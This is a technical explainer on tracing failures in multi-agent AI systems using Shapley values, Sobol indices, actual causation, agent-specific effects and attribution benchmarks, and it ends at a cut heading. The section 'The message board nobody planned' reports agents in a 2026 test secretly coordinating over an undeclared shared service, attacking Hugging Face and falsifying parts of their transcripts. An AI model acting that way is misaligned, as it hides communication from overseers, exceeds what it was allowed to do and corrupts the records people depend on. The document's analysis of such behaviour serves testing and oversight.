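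Shah pairs each random order with its reverse. A message that comes before another in one order comes after it in the reverse, so each pair of orders splits the interaction between two messages equally between them. If messages interact only two at a time, a single pair of orders gives the exact Shapley values, apart from random variation in the continuations. In the refund example, with 20 continuations per combination, estimating a report's share with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 29 orders without pairing, or three pairs (six orders) with it.

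Shah runs a combination again each time it comes up in another order. Reusing the first estimate would make the repeated results match exactly, and the confidence interval would be too narrow. Shah also finishes every order, because stopping once the failure rate stops changing much risks skipping a message that matters late in the order.

Jiang and colleagues propose SLIC, a method that needs no reruns. A language model reads one finished run and traces each scored part of the final answer back to the statements that support it. SLIC turns these links into logical rules, such as "this point needs agent A and agent B", and calculates Shapley values from the rules. Jiang and colleagues tested it on 50 medical questions, with three agents working on separate parts of each question.

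| Method | Average model calls per question | Rank agreement with exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 95.9 | 1.00 |
| Remove one agent at a time | 54.8 | 0.58 |
| SLIC | 13.7 | 0.81 |
| A language model's overall judgement | 13.7 | 0.48 |

The researchers designed this workflow to meet the conditions under which the two kinds of Shapley value should agree, so it is a favourable test. SLIC also relies on a language model to identify which statements supported which others, and one of its recurring errors was missing a second, parallel route to the same result. This method therefore also has trouble with redundant causes, though it could still help a tester build a shortlist for reruns.

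### Randomising what agents do

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, also judged that Shapley values take too much computation. Their method, EMAI, ranks agents in a trained team by how much the team's reward changes when an agent acts at random. Testing every combination of agents at every step would take too long, so EMAI trains a "masking" agent for each team member. At each step, the masking agent either leaves its team member alone or replaces that member's action with a random one. Training rewards the masking agents for randomising as many actions as possible while keeping the team's total reward close to normal. EMAI treats the agents whose actions are rarely randomised as important.

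The masking agents learn together, so EMAI partly accounts for joint effects. But if two team members are interchangeable, the best solution is to randomise one and leave the other alone, so EMAI could rank one low and the other high.

The researchers tested EMAI on seven tasks from a battle game, a football game and a navigation game. When they randomised the action of the highest-ranked agent at each step, the change in reward was 11% to 118% larger than with the agents picked by three other methods. This test favours EMAI because EMAI's training uses the same kind of change. A second test, in which the researchers replaced the top-ranked agent's actions with ones from successful games, is more convincing. In a football counter-attack, this raised the average reward by 1.44, compared with 0.07 for the best of the other methods.

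A language-model version of EMAI would need plausible alternative messages, because a random sentence isn't a believable report, whereas a random move in a football game is still legal.

### What a share of the blame assumes

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the joint effect, messages that play the same role must get the same share, and a message that never changes the outcome must get nothing. The fourth condition, additivity, applies to scores that combine several outcomes. If the shop adds the money it lost to the number of complaints it received, a message's share of the total must equal its share of the losses plus its share of the complaints.

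The equal split of the 0.49 in the refund example is a convention, because no experiment could show that the returns report caused half of something that happened only because both reports were wrong. Even so, the conditions above are often presented as a guarantee of fairness. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses Shapley values to reward and penalise language-model agents in training, and describes the result as a fair distribution. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses them for "fair responsibility allocation" after a failure.

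*Feature Importance* (2023), which concerns statistical models, questions the additivity condition because importance has no obvious reason to add up when inputs interact. It also asks what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that fixing the mathematical problems requires causal reasoning, and that the values are a poor match for what people want from an explanation. The need for causal reasoning is less of a problem here, because the tester reruns the system and so measures causal effects directly, but the mismatch with what people want from an explanation applies in full.

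An engineer can't tell from the shares what to fix. If the tester replaces reports with correct ones instead of redrawing them, the joint effect is 1 and each report's Shapley value is 0.5 under either refund rule. But correcting only one report prevents the refund under the first rule and has no effect under the second. The engineer needs the table of combinations, which the tester had to produce anyway to calculate the shares.

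The shares can also point to the wrong agent. Suppose the refund needs both reports, the returns agent is wrong 30% of the time and the policy agent only 1% of the time, and both were wrong in the recorded run. With redrawn reports, the returns agent gets a share of 0.35 and the policy agent 0.64. The more reliable agent gets the larger share because a second attempt would almost certainly have removed its mistake. The shares describe this run reasonably, but anyone deciding which agent to improve would probably start with the returns agent.

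Jiang and colleagues found that some agents contributed little to the content of the answer, but the whole system failed when the researchers corrupted those agents' output. An agent that only passes reports along might get a share near zero and still be the one that most needs protection.

### Detecting interactions with Sobol indices

Engineers who study computer simulations often ask how much of the variation in a result comes from each input. Sobol indices answer this for many runs at once, whereas the Shapley values above concern one failure. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, give the two standard forms. For an outcome $Y$ and inputs $X_1, \dots, X_n$, the first-order index is

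$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

and the total index is

$$S_{T_i} = \frac{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{-i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where $X_{-i}$ means all the inputs except $X_i$. The first-order index is the share of the variation that comes from input $i$ alone. The total index also includes every interaction that involves input $i$. (It has nothing to do with the total effect of an intervention.) If the inputs are independent, a gap between the two indices means that the input interacts with something. There are also separate indices for each pair, each group of three and so on, but as *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) notes, their number grows exponentially, so people usually calculate only these two.

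The total index is easy to estimate when the outcome either happens or doesn't. The tester redraws one message, keeps the others fixed, and measures how often the outcome changes. Half of that rate is the numerator of the index, and the variance of the outcome is the denominator. Suppose the refund is issued only when both reports are wrong, and each is independently wrong 30% of the time. Redrawing the returns report then changes the outcome in 12.6% of runs, which gives a numerator of 0.063. The variance is 0.09 × 0.91 = 0.082, so the total index is 0.77. As in Morris screening, any randomness in the payment agent would inflate this figure, so the tester has to fix the agent's random draws or average over repeated runs.

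| System | First-order index of each report | Total index of each report |
|---|---|---|
| Refund needs both, independent errors | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Refund needs only one, independent errors | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Refund needs both, errors linked by forged receipts | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The first two rows show an interaction, but not which kind. If each report were wrong half the time, the indices would be 0.33 and 0.67 under both rules. The tester has to look at the combinations to learn whether the reports reinforce or replace each other.

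The third row uses the earlier example of 1,000 claims, some with forged receipts that mislead both agents. Here the indices can't be read as shares of the variation. The two first-order indices add up to 1.04, which is more than 100% of the variation, and each total index is smaller than the first-order index it should include. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) warns that dependent inputs can have both effects. The returns report is credited with the policy report's effect because both are usually wrong on the same claims.

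Iooss and Prieur recommend Shapley effects for dependent inputs. These apply the Shapley rule to shares of variation, so they are never negative and add up to one. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) points out that they can't separate interaction from dependence. In all three rows of the table, each report has a Shapley effect of 0.5. Iooss and Prieur also note that two inputs that determine each other exactly get equal values. If one agent always copies another's report, the copy gets the same credit as the original, even if the payment agent never reads the copy.

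Unlike someone studying recorded data, a tester of AI agents can write the reports and assign right and wrong versions at random, independently of each other and of the receipt. With each report wrong 19% of the time, as in the third row, the first-order index becomes 0.16 and the total index 0.84, which correctly shows a strong interaction. These figures describe how the payment agent combines reports, but not how often wrong refunds occur in the shop, where the errors are correlated.

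### When talking makes errors agree

Communication between agents can also link their errors. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, measured this by having the same agents answer the same questions with and without communication. They combined four open-weight models with five prompt styles to make 20 agents, and used five question sets. In a debate, every agent saw all the others' answers and could revise its own. In a chain, each agent saw the answers of those before it. In a tree, answers passed upwards from pairs of agents, and in a hub, only one agent saw the others' answers.

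For each of 4,325 pairs of agents, the researchers estimated the correlation between one agent being correct and the other being correct. The baseline correlation was 0.35, for agents that used different models and prompts and never communicated. This table shows how much each factor added to that baseline.

| Factor | Added correlation |
|---|---|
| Chain | +0.18 |
| Debate | +0.12 |
| Tree | +0.07 |
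| Hub | +0.01 |
| Same underlying model | +0.10 |
| Same style of prompt | +0.01 |

The reported increase of 0.10 for sharing a model may be unreliable, because it is hard to reconcile with the same analysis's finding that sharing a model explains almost none of the variation between pairs.

Agreement among such agents is weaker evidence than it looks. The average of ten votes with a correlation of 0.35 is roughly as reliable as the average of 2.4 independent votes. With a correlation of 0.53, the figure for a chain, the ten votes are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

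Average accuracy can miss many of the changes that occur when agents answer in a chain. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 31.7% of the agents that were right alone became wrong in a chain, and 9.5% of those that were wrong became right. Average accuracy still rose by 0.6 percentage points because more agents had been wrong alone than right. On school mathematics, the chain corrected 54.5% of wrong answers and spoiled only 6.1% of right ones.

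Huang and colleagues use the comparison in CAGE-CAL, a program that estimates how likely a group's majority answer is to be correct. It represents the agents as two networks, one with communication and one without, and learns from the difference. Given one correct and one incorrect group answer, it ranks the correct one higher 83.6% of the time, against 73.5% for the best earlier trained method. Adding the no-communication network raised the score only from 81.3% to 81.9%, less than the variation between repeats. The evidence from the matched runs that communication links errors is therefore stronger than the evidence from CAGE-CAL that the comparison improves predictions. All four models were small, with at most about 14 billion parameters.

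Linked errors often produce redundant messages. If one agent's mistake spreads to four others, the payment agent receives five wrong messages, and removing any one of them doesn't change the outcome. The tester can change all five together, or restart the run from a point before the first agent wrote its message.

### Causes that single changes miss

Philosophers and lawyers call the one-at-a-time test the "but-for" test, as in "the refund would not have happened but for the returns report." *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) illustrates its weakness with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Her throw is plainly the cause, but it fails the but-for test because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later.

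Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of *actual causation*, the causation of one particular event, to handle such cases. In Halpern's modified version, a set of messages is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The messages and the outcome really occurred.
2. Changing the messages would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other parts of the run held at the values they really had.
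3. No smaller set of messages would do.

If the refund needs both reports, each report is a cause by itself. If it needs only one, neither report meets the second condition alone, but the two together do. Halpern calls each of them *part of a cause*. The two earlier versions of the definition count each report as a full cause, because they let the tester imagine other parts of the run taking values they never had. Under those versions, the returns report is a cause because it would have made the difference if the policy report had been right.

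The second condition matters most when one message produces the outcome before another can. Suppose the payment agent reads the returns report first, pays the refund at once if that report supports the claim, and opens the policy report only if it doesn't. Both reports wrongly support the claim, so the agent pays without opening the policy report. If the tester corrects the returns report, the agent opens the policy report and pays anyway, so the returns report fails the but-for test. But the policy report stayed unopened in the real run. If the tester keeps it unopened while correcting the returns report, the agent doesn't pay. The returns report is therefore a cause of the refund, and the policy report is not a cause or part of one.

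Shapley values don't reflect this distinction. Each combination of reports leads to the same final outcome as when the agent reads both and needs only one, so each report still gets 0.245. Halpern's definition gives a different answer because it also uses what happened between the reports and the payment.

That is also its main weakness, because the verdict depends on what the tester chooses to include in the model. If the model contains only the two reports and the refund, and not which report the agent opened, both reports become parts of a cause again. Halpern says he knows of no way to prove a definition right and can only show that it is useful. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls the Halpern–Pearl definitions by far the most influential, but counts dozens of papers that try to improve on them. *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach* (2013) describes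 finding such causes as computationally intractable in general, but identifies structures for which efficient methods exist.

The definitions also assume that the same inputs always give the same outcome. Language-model agents can violate this assumption, so the tester has to either reuse the original random draws or replace the condition "would have prevented the outcome" with a minimum fall in the failure rate.

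### When testing pairs is enough

For two messages, the interaction is

$$I_{12} = E_{12} - E_1 - E_2$$

where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the falls in the failure rate when the tester changes each message alone, and $E_{12}$ is the fall when they change both. In the refund example with redrawn reports, it is 0.91 − 1.40 = −0.49 if the failure needs both and 0.49 − 0 = +0.49 if it needs only one. (The signs are the reverse of those above because the tester now starts from the recorded run and removes errors instead of restoring them.)

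Testing every pair is practical only after a search has narrowed the list, for example from forty messages, which form 780 pairs, to eight, which form 28. Detecting an interaction also takes about four times as many continuations in total as detecting a single message's effect of the same size, because the estimate combines four failure rates instead of two.

If a failure needs several messages at once, the tester can find them all by changing one message at a time from the recorded run, because changing any of them prevents the failure. Single changes miss messages that can replace each other. Testing pairs is enough when there are two such messages, but if any of three wrong reports would trigger the refund, changing two leaves the third in place. If 17 of 19 agents vote to pay and the majority decides, at least eight must change their votes to change the result, so tests that change only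 one or two votes find nothing.

A tester can check for larger groups by changing all the suspects together. If messages interact only in pairs, the effect of changing three is

$$E_{123} = E_{12} + E_{13} + E_{23} - E_1 - E_2 - E_3$$

With three interchangeable reports, every term on the right is zero, so the formula predicts no effect, but correcting all three stops the refund. A gap like this between the predicted and measured effects shows that testing pairs isn't enough. If the measured effect matches the prediction within its margin of error, the tester has no reason to examine that group of three further.

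When the gap is large, knowing how the system works usually helps more than trying every combination. Messages that come from the same document, underlying model or earlier message are the most likely to be redundant, so the tester can change each such group as a whole.

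## When agents respond to each other or communicate by unknown routes

In the refund system described so far, two agents send reports and a third decides. In many systems, agents also reply to each other. If the payment agent can question the returns agent, a change to the returns report can change the question, which can change the returns agent's reply. The report, the question and the reply can all affect the payment.

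Giving each turn its own variable unrolls this loop into a chain. If $R_t$ is the returns agent's message in round $t$ and $P_t$ is the payment agent's reply, the chain is:

$$R_1 \rightarrow P_1 \rightarrow R_2 \rightarrow P_2 \rightarrow \cdots$$

Suppose the returns agent wrongly believes the item came back. The payment agent either pays at once or asks for a second check. If it asks for a check, it pays afterwards unless the returns agent finds the mistake.

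| | "The item is in the warehouse" | "I think the item is in the warehouse" |
|---|---|---|
| Payment agent asks for a second check | 20% | 70% |
| Returns agent finds its mistake when asked | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong refund | 82% | 37% |

Adding "I think" lowers the rate of wrong refunds by 45 percentage points, and the whole effect passes through the returns agent's second message. If the tester holds that message at "Yes, it's there", the payment agent pays every time with either wording. To measure the new wording's effect in practice, the tester has to let both agents respond. The result then mixes the effect of the changed message with the effects of everything after it, a problem Shah calls the run-forward confound.

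A change can also shrink or grow during a conversation. Suppose that when the returns agent sounds one point more confident, the payment agent's reply becomes $a$ points more confident, and each of those points makes the returns agent's next message $b$ points more confident. After $k$ exchanges, the change is $(ab)^k$ times its original size. With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.9$, a change of 2 points shrinks to 0.4 after five exchanges. With $a = 1.2$ and $b = 1.1$, it grows to 8. Real conversations are less regular than this, but we can't infer much about the effect on the final decision from a small effect on the next reply.

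### Measuring the effect that passes through one agent

A tester may want to know how much of an effect depends on a particular agent's response. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI system that suggests treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician who can override it. The system suggested treatment C, and the patient did badly. A counterfactual test shows that suggesting treatment E would have led to a better outcome. But E may be no better as a treatment, and suggesting it might have helped only because the clinician would have overridden it.

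Their method combines parts of two runs in a third. In the refund system, suppose a supervisor agent can stop any payment and does so when the case file looks doubtful. The tester changes the returns report from "in the warehouse" to "in the warehouse, but the label is damaged".

| Run | Returns report | Supervisor | Payment agent | Wrong refund? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Original | Does nothing | Approves | Yes |
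| Altered | Damaged label | Stops the payment | Approves | No |
| Combined | Original | Stops the payment, as in the altered run | Approves, as in the recorded run | No |

The supervisor-specific effect is the difference between the combined run and the recorded run. Here that difference is the prevented refund, which is the whole effect of the new wording. To get the effect through the payment agent, the tester builds another combined run, with the payment agent's action from the altered run and the supervisor's from the recorded run. The payment agent approves the refund in both the altered and recorded runs, so this effect is zero. The damaged label didn't make the payment agent more careful, and a shop without a supervisor would gain nothing from the new wording.

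In general, let $a^*$ be the original action, $a$ the alternative and $N$ the chosen group of agents. The effect on the probability of outcome $y$ is

$$ASE^{N} = P(y_{a^*})_{M^{do(I)}} - P(y_{a^*})_{M}$$

where $M$ is the model of the system and $I$ is a set of interventions on later actions. Agents in $N$ do what they would have done after $a$, and all the others do what they would have done after $a^*$.

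An older approach, the path-specific effect, cuts the routes that don't interest the tester and lets the chosen agent respond to what remains. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that this can fail when agents interact repeatedly. Suppose the clinician ignores the AI system's suggestions and takes over whenever the patient becomes critical. Cutting the route from the treatment to the patient's next condition hides the change in condition from the clinician, so the measured effect through the clinician is always zero. If the tester restores that route, the measured effect can be nonzero even when the clinician never overrides anything.

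Like the effects of single messages, agent-specific effects may not add up to the total effect. If the damaged label would have led both the supervisor and the payment agent to stop the refund, each would get full credit for preventing it.

### What the calculation assumes

The method needs a model without loops, which unrolling provides. It also assumes that the random influences on different variables are independent. This assumption fails if two agents read the same forged receipt and the model leaves out the receipt.

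The strongest assumption is noise monotonicity. The tester orders each agent's possible actions and assumes that, in every situation, a larger random draw never leads to an earlier action in that order. Without an assumption like this, the tester can't determine from recorded runs what an agent would have done in a different situation with the same random draw. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that a model with this property can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in the systems they study, so the tester can't tell from observed behaviour which order is right.

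The answer can depend on the order chosen. Suppose the payment agent has these probabilities, and it asked for more information in the recorded run.

| Action | After the original report | After the altered report |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 20% | 50% |
| Ask for more information | 30% | 30% |
| Pay | 50% | 20% |

If the actions are ordered refuse, ask, pay, then the draw was between 0.2 and 0.5, because the agent asked after the original report. After the altered report, every draw below 0.5 leads to a refusal, so the agent would certainly have refused. If the order is ask, refuse, pay, then the draw was below 0.3, and the agent would certainly have asked again.

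In one of their simulations, six agents move through a network and try to spread out evenly. The researchers knew the true causal model, so they could check the estimates. Errors of up to 0.05 in the agents' assumed probability of acting at random did little harm to the estimates, but assuming the wrong order of actions could make them much worse.

Their other simulation covers sepsis treatment over up to 20 rounds, with computer programs acting as both the AI system and the clinician. From failed runs, the researchers selected 9,197 alternative actions that would each have raised the estimated chance of success by at least 80 points. Even when the clinician had considerable trust in the AI system, nearly 40% of the AI system's alternatives had a clinician-specific effect above 75 points. Many changes that looked like better treatment decisions therefore depended on how the clinician would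 have responded. When the clinician always accepted the AI system's choice, the clinician-specific effect fell to zero, as expected, while the path-specific effect stayed above zero. The true causal model was unknown, but five other randomly chosen orders gave similar results.

Testers who control a language model's sampling can reuse the actual random draws and don't need to assume an order of actions. But the combined run is harder to build with text, because in a message from the altered run, a supervisor may refer to a damaged label that nobody has mentioned in the combined run. The method therefore suits short actions such as "stop" and "approve" better than long messages.

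### Why agents in one system make a poor control group

Suppose a shop has ten payment agents, and a tester wants to know whether a warning about forged receipts helps. The tester could warn five agents and compare them with the other five, but if the agents share notes, the warned agents may pass the warning on. Statisticians call it interference when the treatment of one unit affects the outcome of another.

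The tester can address this problem by comparing whole copies of the system. In this example, the tester runs 20 copies in which no agent gets the warning, 20 in which half the agents do, and 20 in which all do.

| Agents who get the warning | Wrong refunds by warned agents | Wrong refunds by unwarned agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% |
| Half | 5% | 8% |
| All | 4% | – |

Within the half-warned copies, the warning seems to reduce wrong refunds by only 3 points. Comparing fully warned copies with unwarned ones gives the real benefit, which is 16 points. The half-warned copies are still useful for measuring the effect of the shared notes, which lower the unwarned agents' rate of wrong refunds by 12 points compared with agents in copies without any warning.

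Interference can also exaggerate an effect. If customers refused by a warned agent try an unwarned one, the warned agents might pay 5% of bad claims and the unwarned ones 35%. The warning seems to reduce these payments by 30 percentage points, but the shop still pays 20% of bad claims overall.

Agents in the same copy tend to make the same mistakes, so the number of copies matters more than the number of agents. The tester should calculate one score per copy or resample whole copies, as with repeated runs of one task.

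### One edited message and a lasting rule

Changing one message shows how the agents respond to that change under their current setup. But a new rule, such as "always state how certain you are", applies to every message, and agents may adapt to it over time.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* contains both kinds of change. In its main experiment, pairs of agents played ten rounds of a game, each choosing A or B every round. In half the games, the agents also exchanged one short, non-binding sentence before each choice. The researchers ran 19,200 games with four small open-weight models and measured how often an agent's choice differed from its previous one. Allowing messages lowered this rate from 63.8% to 18.9%.

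The researchers then took decisions from the games with messages and removed only the partner's latest message from the history. The table gives the reduction in switching, in percentage points, from each kind of message.

| Model | Messages in every round | The latest message alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.2 | 12.9 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 73.5 | −0.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.5 | −0.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 8.3 | 4.4 |

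In the most striking case, Granite, letting the agents talk throughout the game nearly stopped them from switching, but the last message they received had almost no effect. The paper suggests that Granite's steadier play came from the accumulated history, including earlier messages and the agents' own statements. A tester who removed one message and found no effect could easily and wrongly conclude that communication was useless.

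The columns aren't directly comparable. Earlier messages had already made the agents steadier by the time the researchers removed the latest one, so that message had less switching left to prevent. The first column also comes from games the agents played, while the second comes from the models' probabilities at saved points. Even so, the gap for Granite is too large to ignore.

Adaptation can also make a lasting change less effective than a single edit. Suppose the shop tells the payment agent to distrust any returns report without a shelf number. The payment agent refuses more claims at first. After a while, the returns agent responds to the refusals by adding a shelf number to every report, including the wrong ones, and the payment agent starts granting wrong refunds again. A test on one report would show only the early benefit. To test the rule, the tester has to apply it from the start,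 run many claims in sequence, and score the early and late ones separately. The sequence is unnecessary if the agents start each claim with an empty history and no shared memory, because such agents can't adapt unless somebody changes them.

### Whether a message's effect depends on what came before

The same study tested whether agents read a message differently depending on what their partner had done in the previous round. It used 38,400 decisions from 1,920 of the games with messages. In each game, A is the cooperative choice, in that both players do better if both choose A than if both choose B. For each decision, the researchers rewrote the previous round so that the receiving agent had chosen A and its partner had chosen either A or B. They then supplied one of two standard messages, in which the partner said it would aim either for the outcome that was good for both or for its own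 highest score. This made four versions of each decision, with everything else unchanged.

The table shows how the selfish message changed the expected rate of switching compared with the cooperative one, in percentage points.

| Model | Partner last chose A | Partner last chose B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.2 | −3.6 | −0.2 |
| Falcon 3 7B | +39.8 | −0.8 | +19.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +11.9 | −24.3 | −6.2 |
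| Granite 3.3 8B | +19.9 | −12.7 | +3.6 |

In three of the four models, the selfish message clearly made choices less steady after A and steadier after B. Averaging over the two histories would hide most of this effect, and all of it for Qwen. The paper's measure of this dependence on history is half the difference between the two history columns. It ranges from 3.4 points for Qwen to 20.3 for Falcon, and every 95% confidence interval excludes zero. Qwen showed no clear dependence in one of the four games.

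This is good evidence that the partner's last move matters, but it doesn't test the effect of the whole relationship, because the researchers left the earlier rounds unchanged. The rewritten move could therefore contradict a long record of the opposite behaviour. The dependence also appeared early and didn't build steadily over the ten rounds, as it might have if the agents had gradually learned whether to trust each other. The study measured steadiness rather than the quality of the choices, and it used small models.

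To test the relationship between the returns agent and the payment agent in the refund system, a tester could prepare two histories that end with the same exchange. In one, the returns agent's last 20 reports were all correct, and in the other, five of them were wrong. The tester would follow each history with the same new report in some runs and a placebo in others. If the report raises the payment rate over the placebo by 60 percentage points after the good record and by 20 after the poor one, the payment agent takes the returns agent's record into account.

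### How differences grow over a discussion

A tempting way to follow a change through a discussion is to count how often the edited and unedited versions disagree after each round. This can fail completely, because random sampling makes them disagree anyway. If the agents favour payment with probability $p$ in one version and $q$ in the other, independent runs of the two versions disagree with probability

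$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q = (p-q)^2 + p(1-p) + q(1-q)$$

The cheap-talk study uses this formula to compare consecutive rounds of one game, but it applies equally to two versions of a run. The first term on the right comes from the difference between the versions, and the other two come from chance. If both versions favour payment half the time, they disagree in 50% of comparisons. They still do if the edit raises the rate in one version to 70%, so the count does not show the 20-point effect. The tester should instead estimate the payment rate in each version after every round and check whether the gap widens.

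Small changes can have large effects. In an example from *ReplayRCA* with a single agent handling a late delivery, correcting an email near the end of a 44-step run led to success in five of five continuations, compared with one of five for a placebo. Proposed corrections that differed by only one step, or only in the details given to the same tool, had widely different success rates. However, each version was continued only five times, and the example doesn't involve a discussion between agents.

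Evidence from discussions is mostly about accuracy. *Talk Isn’t Always Cheap* reports that debate between models can lower accuracy over time, even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones, and that models often abandon right answers in response to their peers' reasoning. This decline is consistent with one early mistake spreading, but several agents could also have made separate mistakes later. To tell these apart, a tester would have to correct the early mistake and rerun the rest of the debate.

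*Introspecter*, an open-source tool, lets testers do this. A user marks the point where a debate seems to have gone wrong, changes an agent's state there, and simulates the rest of the debate. For example, if three agents agree on a wrong answer in the second round, the user could correct one agent's answer and see whether the others adopt the correction or persuade that agent to return to the wrong answer. Another mode assigns each agent a position to defend and requires it to cite sources. People can also take part in the debates, but their memories can't be reset, so anyone who has seen the original ending is no longer a neutral participant in the rerun.

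A further experiment in the cheap-talk study shows how much can change when each altered choice becomes part of the history. The researchers compared Qwen's internal states after the cooperative and selfish messages and identified the component that distinguished them. They removed it every time Qwen chose an action, but otherwise let the games continue normally. Removing it in one layer of the network raised switching from 6% to 70%. Qwen's choices stayed confident, so the removal hadn't simply made them random. Because the researchers removed the component in every round, the result doesn't show how far a single change would spread. They also didn't check whether removing a random component would have the same effect.

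### Routes missing from the tester's diagram

All these tests assume the tester knows how information travels. Agents may also share files, a database, a long-term memory or a search index, and developers don't always think of these as ways to communicate. Suppose the returns agent sends its report and also saves a note in the customer's file, and the payment agent reads the file before deciding. The tester knows about the report but not the note.

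| What the tester blocks | Refunds paid in 100 continuations |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 |
| The report | 85 |
| The note | 87 |
| Both | 10 |

The returns agent almost completely determines the outcome. Withholding the report lowers the payment rate by only 5 points because the report and the note can replace each other, so this test makes the agent's influence look small.

The tester can look for hidden routes by changing what the sender knows. They give the returns agent a corrected warehouse record that no other agent can read, so that everything it writes afterwards can change. If this lowers the payment rate from 90% to 5%, while correcting only the report lowers it to 85%, most of the information is probably travelling by a route other than the report. The report that the agent writes from the corrected record may also differ in tone or detail from the tester's corrected version, which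 could account for some of the gap.

A tester can also put a made-up shelf number in the returns agent's private record, withhold the agent's report, and search the other agents' inputs for that number. Finding it proves that another route exists. Its absence is weaker evidence that there is none, because an agent can pass on its conclusion without the number.

Hidden storage can also link runs that should be separate. If the customer's file is outside the saved state, a note from one continuation may still be there when the next one starts. The payment agent in the placebo condition could then read a note from the condition with the real report. More repeats won't remove this interference between the two arms of the test. Before each continuation, the tester has to reset every place where agents can write.

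### The message board nobody planned

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 of them found an undeclared route, a shared internal service that they used as a message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

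The agents' results were not independent, and a test that changed one agent's instructions could have affected hundreds of others. Agents also communicated outside the main board, using other parts of the same service and passing some files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication on the shared service.

The case also has the redundancy that makes tests of single messages unreliable. One agent started the main board by posting a request for help, and more than 50 others joined within hours. Unknown to that agent, others had begun using a different board about five hours earlier, so removing its request might only have moved the discussion elsewhere.

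Answering that question would require a rerun, which the investigators couldn't do with the main model. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators did have access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for the other 5%, but they mainly used it to help read about 1,300 transcripts. Before this investigation, METR had said that outside researchers should be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

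Access to the model wouldn't have been enough for an exact rerun. Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and the agents had falsified parts of at least 7% of them. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators could only approximate the order of events. With hundreds of agents reading and writing on the same message board, a message that arrives a few minutes late in the rerun may reach agents that have already chosen another plan. A more practical experiment would start many smaller groups from similar conditions, give half of them a working message board, and compare them with the other half.

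## Checking whether the diagnosis is right

After a search, the tester has a diagnosis, such as "the shop paid because the returns report wrongly listed the item as being in the warehouse". The table compares four ways to check it.

| Check | What the tester does | How a wrong diagnosis can pass | How a right diagnosis can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Compares the diagnosis with the step that people chose after reading the run | A simple rule predicts which step people choose | People chose another step that also contributed |
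| Planted error | Puts a known error into a run and sees whether the method finds it | The planted text looks odd enough to stand out | The run also contains a natural mistake, which the method names |
| Repair | Corrects the step and continues the run | The correction works around the real error | A separate mistake still makes the run fail |
| Fresh runs | Predicts what will happen in new runs, then runs them | The prediction is too vague to fail | The new runs lack the conditions that produced the error |

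Testers can measure how often a method is right by using labelled failures and planted errors, where the cause is already known. For a new failure, they have to repair the suspected cause and check whether fresh runs succeed.

### Agreement with human labels

The best-known set of labelled failures, Who&When (2025), contains 184 failed multi-agent runs. People marked the agent and step responsible for each failure, and the best method that used a language model to read the transcripts named the right step only about 14% of the time. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, report that later methods have reached 52% on runs with automatically generated teams and 28% on runs with hand-built teams.

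Missing information explains some of the difficulty, because Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that this makes at least 21% of the failures in Who&When impossible to attribute reliably. They built TraceElephant, a set of 220 labelled failures with complete records, from two multi-agent systems and a single-agent coding system. A model that could search the complete record identified the labelled step in 30.3% of cases, against about 17% when it lacked the agents' inputs and the description of the system. According to *ReCast* (2026), the multi-agent runs have about 25 candidate steps on average, and a random guess among 25 would be right 4% of the time. The stronger models tested included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and newer ones may do better.

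Experts don't always agree on the right answer either. In TraceElephant, before the experts discussed the uncertain cases, their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the refund run, both reports were wrong and the payment depended on both, so two careful readers could easily blame different reports.

Which agent is at fault also depends on the labelling rule. TraceElephant assigns fault to an agent that fails to catch an error if catching it was that agent's job. If the payment agent's instructions tell it to confirm every return with the warehouse, the payment agent is at fault under this rule, while one of the reporting agents is at fault under a rule based on the earliest mistake.

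### The last-step shortcut

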